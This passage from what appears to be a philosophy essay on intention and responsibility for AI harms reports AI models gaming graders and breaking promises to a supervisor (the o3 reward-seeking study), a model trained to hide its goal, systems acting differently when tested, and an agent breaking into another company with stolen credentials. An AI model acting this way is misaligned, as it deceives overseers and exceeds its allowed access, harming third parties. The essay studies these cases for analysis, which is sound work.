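The proof uses a planner that produces the agent's policy $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. With this planner, every reward function is consistent with $\pi$, so even an observer who knew what the agent would do in every possible situation could not rule any of them out.

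For example, suppose that a benefits clerk pays every claim that comes with documents and refuses every claim that comes without them. Here are two opposite reward functions:

| Claim | $R$ for paying | $R$ for refusing | $-R$ for paying | $-R$ for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With documents | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Without documents | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Three different clerks could pay the first claim and refuse the second. A rational clerk with reward function $R$ wants documented claims paid and always picks the action with the highest reward. An anti-rational clerk with reward function $-R$ wants documented claims refused but always picks the action with the lowest reward, and so gets every decision wrong by their own standard. An indifferent clerk, whose reward is always zero, may make the same decisions out of habit. Watching more decisions would not help tell them apart, because all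 three explanations predict the same decision on every claim.

We cannot decide between these explanations by choosing the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning the rational clerk into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, so the program is hardly any longer. The program for the indifferent clerk needs little more than the policy itself, which any explanation has to reproduce. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations like adding a minus sign are short.

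Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation of a real person's behavior is more complex than the silly ones. It has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is, such as how much an irrelevant number in someone's mind changes what they will pay for chocolate or wine. They support this claim with examples but do not prove it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic case than the anti-rational clerk. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and has concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. Her reward functions in the two stories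 are exact opposites, but calling is sensible in both because her beliefs about Bob's hand also differ.

If Alice were a computer program, we might tell the stories apart by checking whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if we know what the program's variables stand for, and in a neural network we often don't. We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we would still rely on many assumptions about people.

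Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting rationally, and observation alone cannot establish them. One is that people usually choose what they think will get them what they want, which rules out the anti-rational clerk. Another is that most people want ordinary things, such as money and safety. A third is that people who explain their plans to a colleague in private usually mean what they say. Courts need this third assumption more than they might realise, because a policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers everything a person does, including what they write. An email that states a company's purpose is therefore, strictly speaking, just more behaviour to interpret.

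The theorem is therefore no reason to doubt that we can find out what people intend. We make these assumptions about each other all the time, and they usually work. Making them about an AI system is riskier, because its goals may be unusual and its written reasoning may be a poor guide to what it does.

### Testing for intention by guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues infer intentions from behaviour by assuming that agents are rational. Roughly, an agent does something in order to cause an outcome if it would have no need to do so were the outcome guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were certain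 to be destroyed anyway. Destroying the car was therefore a side effect that he foresaw but did not intend.

In a simplified form, the definition is that an agent following policy $\pi$ intends to cause the outcomes $Y$ if there is some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}].$$

The left side is how well the agent expects to do with its actual policy, where $U$ measures how good things are for the agent. The right side is how well it expects to do with the alternative if the outcomes $Y$ turn out as they would under $\pi$. If the alternative is then at least as good, the agent's reason for choosing $\pi$ over it was to cause $Y$. Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. Suppose someone gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to pay less tax, and would keep the money if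 she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because adding it to the set makes no difference.

An observer usually can't measure $U$ or see what the agent believes, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. In Anscombe's example, we could convince the man at the pump that the chiefs were already dead. He would stop if he had been pumping only to kill them, but carry on if he was just filling the tank.

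Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent always finds the best policy when its environment changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. This is a strong assumption of rationality. The behavioural test shows which outcomes the agent's behaviour depends on, but we need the assumption to conclude that the agent wants those outcomes, because an anti-rational agent with the opposite wants could change its behaviour in exactly the same cases.

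They apply the test to CoinRun. Putting the coin directly in front of the original system guarantees that it will get the coin, but it still runs to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason for it to run there. Another version, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer heads for the end once it has the coin, so by this definition it did intend to get the coin. The test distinguishes two systems that would look the same on the original levels.

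Language models are harder to test. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, that they thought they were having a heart attack, and asked whether to chew aspirin. It told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When they added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

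But the same method gave a strange result when Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated the instructions, but refused when the prompt also said that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the English text named C-4, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4, and it is hard to write a sentence that guarantees an outcome without having other effects. These were demonstrations on single prompts, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet the assumptions of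 their theory.

Testing is also less likely to reveal an agent's purpose if the agent can tell that it is being tested. A man who suspects a trick may keep pumping after we tell him the chiefs are dead. Software, too, can behave one way under test and another in use.

### How the two kinds of opacity come apart

To compare systems for both kinds of opacity, we have to pick one observer, such as an outside engineer who has a system's complete code or weights but has never spoken to anyone who built it.

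| | Can see what it is for | Cannot see what it is for |
|---|---|---|
| **Can see how it works** | A published tax calculator | Volkswagen's emissions software |
| **Cannot see how it works** | A cancer classifier | A model with a hidden goal |

An engineer can match each line of a tax calculator to a tax rule, and the program's purpose is obvious. No one can read a cancer classifier's weights, but its purpose is also clear, at least as far as estimating the chance of cancer. An assistant with a hidden goal might give useful answers while its behaviour is directed at something else. Researchers have deliberately trained models like this to see whether others could find the goal. An engineer could read Volkswagen's software step by step but would see only a set of odd engine settings unless they recognised the conditions of an official emissions test.

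Neither kind of opacity implies the other, but a mechanism can be evidence of a purpose. A later version of the Volkswagen software checked whether the steering wheel was turning, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for emissions controls to depend on that. Tools that make models easier to understand might likewise expose a hidden goal, but they would help much less in finding out why a hospital had bought a cancer classifier.

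### Volkswagen's emissions software

The Volkswagen case did not involve machine learning, but it is unusually well documented because the company admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. American regulators test a car's emissions on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to apply. The supervisors realised that they could not build a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough customers, so they had engineers design software that recognised the test. The car met the limits during a test, but on the road it switched to a mode that sometimes emitted 35 times as much as the standard allowed.

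The idea came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006 an engineer emailed colleagues about the "acoustic function", as he called it, in the Audi software. He warned that they absolutely could not use it as it was, because it was purely a way to beat the test. The harmless name disguises an act by redescribing it, a practice that concerned Anscombe. *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life, gives the example of calling the killing of innocent people "collateral damage".

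Junior engineers objected that autumn, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a November meeting, employees explained to him what the software did and what it was for. He told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. His successor approved the project again after a heated meeting in October 2007, knowing the cars could not pass emissions tests without the software. The company then advertised the cars as "clean diesel".

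For its larger engines, Audi made software that injected less AdBlue, an exhaust-cleaning fluid, on the road than in emissions tests. The plea agreement gives the reasons in an order much like Anscombe's. The software injected less fluid to reduce consumption, so that the car could have a smaller tank and therefore a bigger boot, which would make it easier to sell. Drivers and regulators could not follow this chain because they did not know that the amount of fluid depended on whether the car was being tested.

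In 2012, parts began to fail in some cars with the smaller engine. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They explained this to two supervisors with a document showing how the software worked, and both supervisors told them to destroy the document. The engineers then made the cars start in road mode and added the steering-wheel check, since nobody turns the wheel during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance, and employees told customers and regulators that the 2014 update was an improvement. A mechanic who believed this could have answered "Why are you installing that?" sincerely, and would have been in the same position as a man at the pump who had not heard about the poison.

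The software started to come to light in about March 2014, when Volkswagen employees learned the results of road tests that West Virginia University researchers had run on three diesel cars. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit for the official test. California's regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency asked Volkswagen why. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and in October employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems.

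The regulators were in roughly the situation that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. High emissions on the road could come from a company that wanted clean cars and had made engineering mistakes, or from one that wanted to pass the test with dirty cars and had succeeded. Volkswagen's employees encouraged the first explanation. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions, ran more of their own tests, and threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, an employee disobeyed instructions and told the California officials that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers and on the road. Two weeks later a supervisor admitted that there was a defeat device, the legal term for such software, but falsely implied that he had not known about it.

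Meanwhile, some employees had begun deleting documents because they expected an order to preserve them. The company later recovered many of these documents and gave prosecutors the findings of its own investigation. It pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. About 585,000 cars had contained the software. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* page, the engineering company IAV also agreed to pay a $35 million penalty for knowingly helping to design the software.

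The purpose was therefore hidden from regulators for years, but many people inside the company knew it, and their emails and meetings eventually revealed it. Machine learning could have made the purpose much harder to establish. Suppose the engineers had trained a model to control the exhaust, with an objective function that rewarded passing the test and using little AdBlue. The model might have learned to recognise the test without anyone deciding that it should. There would then have been no "acoustic function" for an engineer to warn colleagues about, and the emails might have shown only that the managers wanted good test results and a small tank.

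## Tracing human intent through the making and use of an AI system

In the imagined version of the Volkswagen case, someone decided what training would reward, though no one decided to cheat. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that such decisions tie everything an AI system does to human intentions, so we can always trace a harm back to people. Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits over social media algorithms, is mainly concerned with legal liability. But if the argument also works for moral responsibility, there are no responsibility gaps of the kind Matthias described.

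### Hilbert's unbroken chain

Machine learning cannot begin until someone specifies an objective function. Hilbert points out that this is true of every variety. In supervised learning, people label the examples and decide how to penalise wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, they decide what earns a reward. Even in "unsupervised" learning a researcher chooses what to optimise, and Hilbert compares the system to an employee whose boss sets targets but not methods. People then make further choices, which gives five layers of intention:

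- **Objective function:** an investor or developer decides what training will reward.
- **Training and alignment:** the developer selects the data, designs the network and uses human feedback to correct its behaviour.
- **Deployment:** a company picks the application, the audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards.
- **User interaction:** a user writes the prompt.
- **Duty of care:** users and operators watch for harm and step in when they see signs of it.

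Hilbert concludes that an AI system's output is "a composite of layered human intents" and compares this to bringing up a child. Parents choose the language and values, a school adds its discipline, and a coach gives the instructions on the day.

Hilbert accepts that hardly anyone intends a particular harmful output. Each person's responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. A manufacturer who makes a die that can land on only one side knows the result of every roll and so intends it. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. Suppose that some damage follows whenever the fair die lands on the same number five times in a row. Its maker doesn't want this and can't say when it will happen, but can easily work out how often. (Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01%, which is about right for one particular number.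 For any number it is 1 in 1,296, or 0.08%.) A clear warning might shift responsibility to whoever rolls the die, but without one it stays with the maker.

On this view, a language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer chose the process that made some words more likely than others, but not the words that a given user saw. Hilbert grades the developer's fault on a scale from American criminal law. The levels, from most to least serious, are purpose (wanting the harm), knowledge (being practically certain of it), recklessness (knowingly taking a serious risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed).

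When a company has enough users, even rare events become predictable. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT each week show signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. OpenAI therefore can't claim to be surprised that vulnerable people use its product, though the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, and OpenAI can't tell in advance which conversation will go badly. Matthias thought that a statistical fact about elevators could not make their manufacturer responsible for a particular wait, but Hilbert replies that the manufacturer chose the statistics.

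Hilbert argues that the chain would break only if a system replaced its own objective function with one that does not derive from any human input. No existing system can do this. If one model supplies the rewards for training another, the chain gets longer, but a person still gave the first model its instructions.

### The hospital risk score, layer by layer

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

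The researchers obtained the software's scores, the data behind them and the later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's system automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

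The software's stated goal was to predict health needs, but it predicted the cost of care. Black patients have less access to treatment, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick White patients, and the software gave them lower scores as a result. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

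At the objective-function layer, the developer chose cost as a stand-in for need. Because of teleological opacity, people who knew only the stated goal could not see this choice. Even someone who knew that the software predicted cost could not have told why. The developer might have wanted to save hospitals money, or might have wanted a number that was easy to get. Both explanations are plausible, since hospitals value these programmes for reducing costs as well as for improving care. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that the researchers thought the choice reasonable up to a point, because sicker people tend to cost more.

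At the training layer, the software drew on insurance claims, which record only the care that patients received. The developer could read every claim and still not see untreated illnesses. This is a case of link opacity, because cost rises with illness but not by the same amount for everyone. Checking the model against its objective function would not have revealed the problem, since the score predicted cost accurately for both groups.

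At the deployment and user layers, hospitals and doctors acted on a score whose meaning differed by race. A doctor who knew a patient well could have corrected a score in the middle range, but the system did not refer patients below the 55th percentile to a doctor at all. On the duty of care, Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021) reports that Obermeyer said in a 2021 talk that the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors and the patients had all missed the bias. It was harder for outsiders to catch because companies rarely let researchers see both the data and the objective function of such software.

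The complexity of the model's calculations hid very little that mattered. The researchers found the bias by comparing patients' scores with their illnesses, and Obermeyer argued that a regulator could do the same without examining the model's internal calculations. The researchers did need to know the objective function to explain where the bias came from. When they told the manufacturer, it confirmed the result on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with them on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted illnesses. Chicago Booth reports that this version cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

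People made deliberate decisions at every layer, and there is no sign that any of them wanted Black patients to get less help. On Hilbert's scale, the developer was probably negligent at worst. Unequal access to health care in the United States was well known, and the developer's later check shows that it could get the data it needed. But other companies, academic groups and parts of the government were also measuring need by cost, which may show that the mistake was easy to make or that a whole industry was careless.

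### Why intentions at every layer are not enough

Hilbert's argument depends less on intention than its title suggests. The developer of the risk score intended to predict cost, and presumably would have done so even if Black patients had been certain to lose places whatever it did. By Ward and colleagues' test, their loss of places was therefore an unintended side effect. Hilbert quotes Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their ends, but passing over sick patients was not a means of predicting what they would cost.

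The developer could be blameworthy because it should have foreseen the harm. Critics of Matthias had already made this point without tracing any chain of intentions. And if a harm was unforeseeable, someone's choice of objective function doesn't help show that they are to blame for it.

The comparison with children has the same problem. When a court holds parents responsible for their child's cyberbullying, it does so because they failed to supervise the child, not because they intended the bullying. Hilbert also mentions the keeper of a wild animal, who may be strictly liable, meaning the keeper must pay for the damage even after taking every precaution. Strict liability compensates the victim without making the keeper blameworthy. So even if Hilbert is right that the law can always find someone to pay, there could still be harms for which no one is to blame.

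Intentional acts at every layer also don't, by themselves, make anyone responsible for the result. The house that a storm wrecked had an architect, a builder and a buyer, who all made deliberate choices. In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) argues that training data carry human purposes too, because people contribute to them by publishing texts online. If so, someone who posted a recipe in 2012 performed an intentional act that helped shape a chatbot's output, but no one would hold them responsible for the chatbot's answers about medicine.

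In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person has pressed a button. When a part is missing one day, the robots keep working and make a substitute out of other parts, so the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible, since they could neither foresee nor control the change. He also denies that the robots decided anything, because they were running a program that allowed for adaptation.

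Hilbert would look further back, to whoever built a factory that improvises when it could have stopped. This is the right place to look, but the builder may not be at fault. A builder who let the robots improvise with the brakes is probably to blame for a crash. But if the builder limited them to cup holders and tested the results, and someone was still hurt in a way that no one could have expected, perhaps no one is to blame. Hilbert's proposal to divide liability according to each party's share assumes that someone is at fault.

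### A goal that no one chose

Hilbert uses "goal" to mean whatever the objective function encodes. But the system that ran past the coin in CoinRun acquired an unwanted goal without rewriting its objective function. Hilbert's single condition for a break in the chain therefore doesn't cover every way a system could get a goal that no one chose.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies a more worrying example in language models. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, for instance during training. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves just like one trying to satisfy the developers.

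The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, needed to separate what a grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

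The conflict between grader and leadership matters because a model that reads only that the grader likes something might infer that the developers like it too, and do it for their sake. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so a copy could not imitate a model in the text. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may treat such a prompt as a test. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

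The copies then did a coding task in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can't finish the task without it. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between how often the two copies break the promise:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_{\text{task}}, D_{\text{honesty}}) - R(G_{\text{honesty}}, D_{\text{task}})$$

Here $R$ is the rate of broken promises, $G$ is what the grader rewards according to the documents, and $D$ is what the leadership wants.

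| Version of o3 | Grader rewards the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. It mostly kept its promises only when it had learned from the documents that the grader rewards honesty, even though the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model suffers negative consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

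The researchers also tried the method on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or leadership rose during the run. Its preferences among the other parties changed much less, so it was not just becoming more deferential to everyone. To check the method, they trained three other models, each to please either the user, the grader or the leadership, and the method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. In a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

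These results call for caution because they come from unreleased versions of a model that is now old and cover a limited set of tasks. After the extra training, both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than the original had, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The definition of reward-seeking also leaves open whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, it is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted a model whose honesty depended on the grader. The company wanted higher scores on difficult tasks, and training for those scores seems to have produced such a model.

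### Foreseeable categories of harm

Hilbert replies that liability in cases like this requires only that people's intentional decisions made the category of output a foreseeable risk, not that anyone intended the specific output. He thinks that when a model finds a harmful way to serve an objective someone gave it, that person's responsibility deepens rather than disappears.

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents fits this reply well. The operators had turned off the model's safety classifiers to measure its raw ability, and told it to score well on a security test. It used stolen credentials to get into another company's systems, in a campaign of about 17,600 recoverable actions over four and a half days. No one asked for a break-in, but the operators knew that the model was good at hacking, that its usual safeguards were off, and that models sometimes cheat to get a better score.

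The reply also works fairly well for reward-seeking. Developers have known for years that systems exploit flaws in their objective functions, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Since July 2026 they have had a published way to measure this tendency. The method requires training copies of the model, which a hospital that only sends prompts to a vendor's model cannot do. The developer could therefore be culpable for not knowing that a model seeks reward, while the hospital could be honestly surprised by the same behaviour.

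It is less clear how broadly to describe a category. Developers can always foresee that "the model may do something we don't want", so if that is enough, every developer is to blame for every harm. Hardly anyone is to blame if we require them to foresee that "the model will break its promise to a supervisor about this tool", because something that specific is almost never foreseeable. Hilbert asks for an appropriate level of generality, and also whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. We could use the question about design to set the level of generality. A category is narrow enough if a careful person who foresaw it would have known what to do differently.

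In the hospital case, the developer could have foreseen that cost understates the needs of people who get less care. This passes the test because it points to an obvious check. Before anyone had a good way to measure reward-seeking, developers could foresee it in general but couldn't tell whether their own model had it. A reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests precisely because graders reward good behaviour. The main alternatives were to restrict the model or not release it. Whether a developer was at fault for doing neither depends on how much risk was acceptable, which we can't determine from the chain of intentions.

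Hilbert's grading can also leave people with very little responsibility. Suppose a laboratory tells a model to design its successor's training, and the only human instruction is to make the successor more useful. By Hilbert's standard, the chain is unbroken. But the instruction is so vague, and a particular harm might be so hard to foresee, that the standard would assign the people involved very little responsibility for it. If the harm is serious, that could be much less than we feel someone should bear, which is how Da Silva describes a responsibility gap. Hilbert could reply that giving such an open-ended instruction is itself reckless. This would often be true, but we would have to show it case by case.

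### When someone did choose the hidden goal

In other cases someone chose a model's goal deliberately, but this is hard to discover. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise called an "auditing game", where four groups of people tried to work out what goal a model was secretly pursuing. Researchers had trained it to exploit systematic biases in reward models (models that score outputs in place of human raters) and to conceal that it was doing so. Methods from the game later informed audits of production models, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released a replica of the model so others can test their own methods.

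The auditing game's model and the late version of o3 have rather similar goals, since both try to satisfy whatever scores them. But people gave the auditing game's model its goal on purpose, while o3 seems to have acquired its goal as a by-product of training for something else. An auditor who correctly identified either model's goal from its behaviour or weights would still need the developer's records to know whether anyone had intended it. For the auditing game's model, any responsibility gap is at most a lack of proof, because its makers know exactly what they did. With o3, the records might be complete and still contain no decision to make the model reward-seeking.

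### Popa's appeal to human goals

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, uses the philosophy of action to reach a conclusion like Hilbert's. Popa grants that an AI system can have agency in the minimal sense of acting by itself in its environment according to a goal or norm. But while an animal's goals, such as survival, come from its biology, an AI system's goals come from the people who design and approve it, and the system sets only sub-goals that serve those goals. Popa concludes that responsibility stays with people, and that Matthias found a gap because he considered how the machine operates but not what it is for.

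This helps in practice when a system is technically opaque. Popa's main example is an app that monitors mental health and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the risk is uncertain. The designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, which explains the overestimates, but someone who looked only at the software's workings might take them for errors. Even without following a system's calculations, we can also compare what it does with what it is supposed to do, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the risk score.

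Popa is less convincing about Matthias's Mars vehicle. Popa says that when the vehicle falls into a hole, it fails at its goal of exploring the planet, so the designers should take such falls into account, for instance by adding sensors. But Popa allows that they may not be able to anticipate the first fall, and says they should consider such scenarios in future designs. This gives the designers a duty to improve the next vehicle, but doesn't show that they are to blame for losing this one. Popa has a stronger case with another of Matthias's examples, a robot toy that learns to run around an apartment and injures a child, because anyone who designs a toy should expect it to bump into children.

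The o3 results also cast doubt on the claim that AI systems set only sub-goals. Breaking the promise would be a sub-goal of something people wanted if the model's higher goal was to finish the task. But the late version usually gave up on the task when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the leadership in its documents wanted the task done. Its higher goal was therefore neither finishing the task nor doing what the leadership wanted. Its behaviour followed the grader, a piece of software with no purposes of its own. Popa could reply that this goal still comes from human design, but that identifies who caused the goal without showing that it was ever anyone's purpose.

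Popa's approach also depends on knowing what people want. Popa writes that the goals behind a design are intelligible "provided there is transparency", and teleological opacity is the lack of that transparency. Popa recognises that organisations may pursue goals other than those they state, and wants regulators to notice the discrepancy and hold the organisations to account. But the Volkswagen case showed that regulators may notice a discrepancy long before they can find out the reason for it.

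## Does failing to understand a model excuse the people who use it?

People who use a model may know exactly what they want from it and still have no idea how it works. The doctor in the X-ray case wanted to find out whether her patient had cancer, and she did not know that a mark from the scanner was pulling the number down. It seems natural to excuse her. The worry about technical opacity is that the same excuse might cover everyone else as well:

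1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it.
2. People cannot foresee the harms that a model causes if they cannot see how it gets from input to output.
3. No one can see how a model of this kind gets from input to output.
4. So no one is to blame for the harms that it causes.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The third premise is more doubtful than it was a few years ago, because researchers can now trace some outputs to their causes, but it still holds for most hospitals and their doctors. The first two need closer examination.

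### Knowing how often a model fails

Suppose the model's 4% is accurate, so that 4 in every 100 patients who get this number have cancer. A doctor who sends 25 of them home should expect one to have a tumour. She can't tell which one, but she can hardly call a missed tumour unforeseeable when the model had shown her the probability. Blood tests also miss a known share of cases, and a doctor who misuses one can be to blame even if she doesn't understand its chemistry.

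The argument is valid only if "foresee" means the same thing in both premises. If it means knowing when a harm will happen and to whom, the second premise is true but the first is false, as the example of the driver on bald tyres showed. If it means knowing that a kind of harm is likely enough to matter, the first premise is plausible, but the second is false whenever someone has measured how often the model fails.

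A defender of the argument can reply that a failure rate is only an average. Suppose the hospital finds that 2% of its low-scoring patients turned out to have cancer, and considers this acceptable. A tenth of these patients were X-rayed on the make of scanner that leaves the mark, and 11% of them had cancer, compared with 1% of the rest. The 2% average is correct (0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1%), but it greatly understates the risk for one patient in ten. Because no one can see that the model reacts to the mark, no one thinks to sort the records by scanner.

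The philosopher Dina Babushkina describes a similar case. You are deciding whether to adopt an animal you can't see, and an AI system with a high reported success rate estimates how likely the animal is to be a dog. In the photographs used to build the system, every wolf stood in snow, so it classifies animals by their background. The success rate holds only for photographs composed in the same way, and you don't know this.

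In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) relates the problem to the difference between risk, where people can assign fairly strict probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can't determine all the outcomes in advance. Developers and regulators usually face uncertainty, but they have to treat it as risk to set a threshold for what is safe enough.

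So technical opacity can hide where a known failure rate stops applying. Whether this excuses anyone depends on whether they could have found out another way. The hospital could have sorted its records by scanner without knowing anything about the model's calculations.

### What design records and tests can show

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because someone always decided that it was fit for its job and must have had reasons for thinking so. An investigator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected, and how they checked that the finished system did what they wanted, and can also compare the system's inputs and outputs with what happened afterwards. For example, a model might learn that well-dressed people tend to repay their loans. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers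 can easily change them, so Kroll thinks a competent review should reject the model however it calculates its results.

Sometimes people can foresee a harm from the design requirements alone. The news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail decisions. It found that the score wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll points out that this follows mathematically from local arrest rates and the requirement that a given score should mean the same risk for everyone. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose that in both groups below, 60% of the people rated high-risk and 20% of those rated low-risk are later re-arrested.

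| Out of 100 arrestees | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | 50 | 25 |
| Low rating | 50 | 75 |
| Not re-arrested | 60 | 70 |
| Not re-arrested, but had a high rating | 20 (33% of 60) | 10 (14% of 70) |

A rating means the same thing in both groups, yet people in group A who are not later arrested are more than twice as likely to have had a high rating as those in the other group. Anyone who knew the arrest rates and the design requirement could have predicted a gap without seeing the software.

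Kroll argues that calling a system's effects unforeseeable excuses its failures in advance. Doctors can't foresee how every treatment will turn out either, but we hold them to a standard of care and punish them for falling below it. Kroll would likewise call the use of inadequate software malpractice. What people can foresee also depends on whom they ask. The spread of fake news on social media may have been much more obvious to activists and journalism scholars than to the programmers who built the sites, so a company that consulted only programmers would have little basis for claiming that nobody could have foreseen it.

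Kroll goes too far in treating inscrutability as always a choice. A developer can have good reasons for thinking a system fit for use and still be wrong, and Kroll concedes that no audit is certain to uncover how a system works. Testing is also easier when there is a specification to test against. A hospital can list what an X-ray model should do, but no one can list everything that people will ask of a general-purpose language model. Kroll's examples show that opacity doesn't always prevent foresight, but not how many harms a developer who tested carefully would still miss.

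### When ignorance is no excuse

The first premise concerns what a person could have foreseen, so it already rules out some excuses. When someone causes harm in ignorance, we look for an earlier point at which they could have learned better. Their ignorance is culpable if they could have taken a step to learn more, it was fair to expect that step of them, and it would probably have revealed the fact that mattered. A hospital that never opened the vendor's manual was careless, but if the manual didn't mention scanners, its carelessness doesn't explain why it didn't know about the mark.

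Babushkina argues that people who rely on AI for a decision that could hurt someone have a duty to evaluate their reasons for believing its output. They are still free to decide and can usually get more information, so they may be to blame for knowing too little, unless someone deceived or forced them. Someone who uses an image classifier to decide whether to take an animal home to their family should first ask what its success rate is based on. This duty seems fair, though few people would think to ask about the backgrounds of the photographs used. We can expect more of a hospital, which has specialists to consult and puts many more people at risk.

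Blaming people for culpable ignorance is one case of what philosophers call tracing. A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control over the car and little awareness of the road. We still blame her because she chose to drink and then to drive. Porter uses the same idea to argue that people are responsible for what an AI system does because they decided to hand a task over to it.

### Tracing responsibility to the decision to delegate

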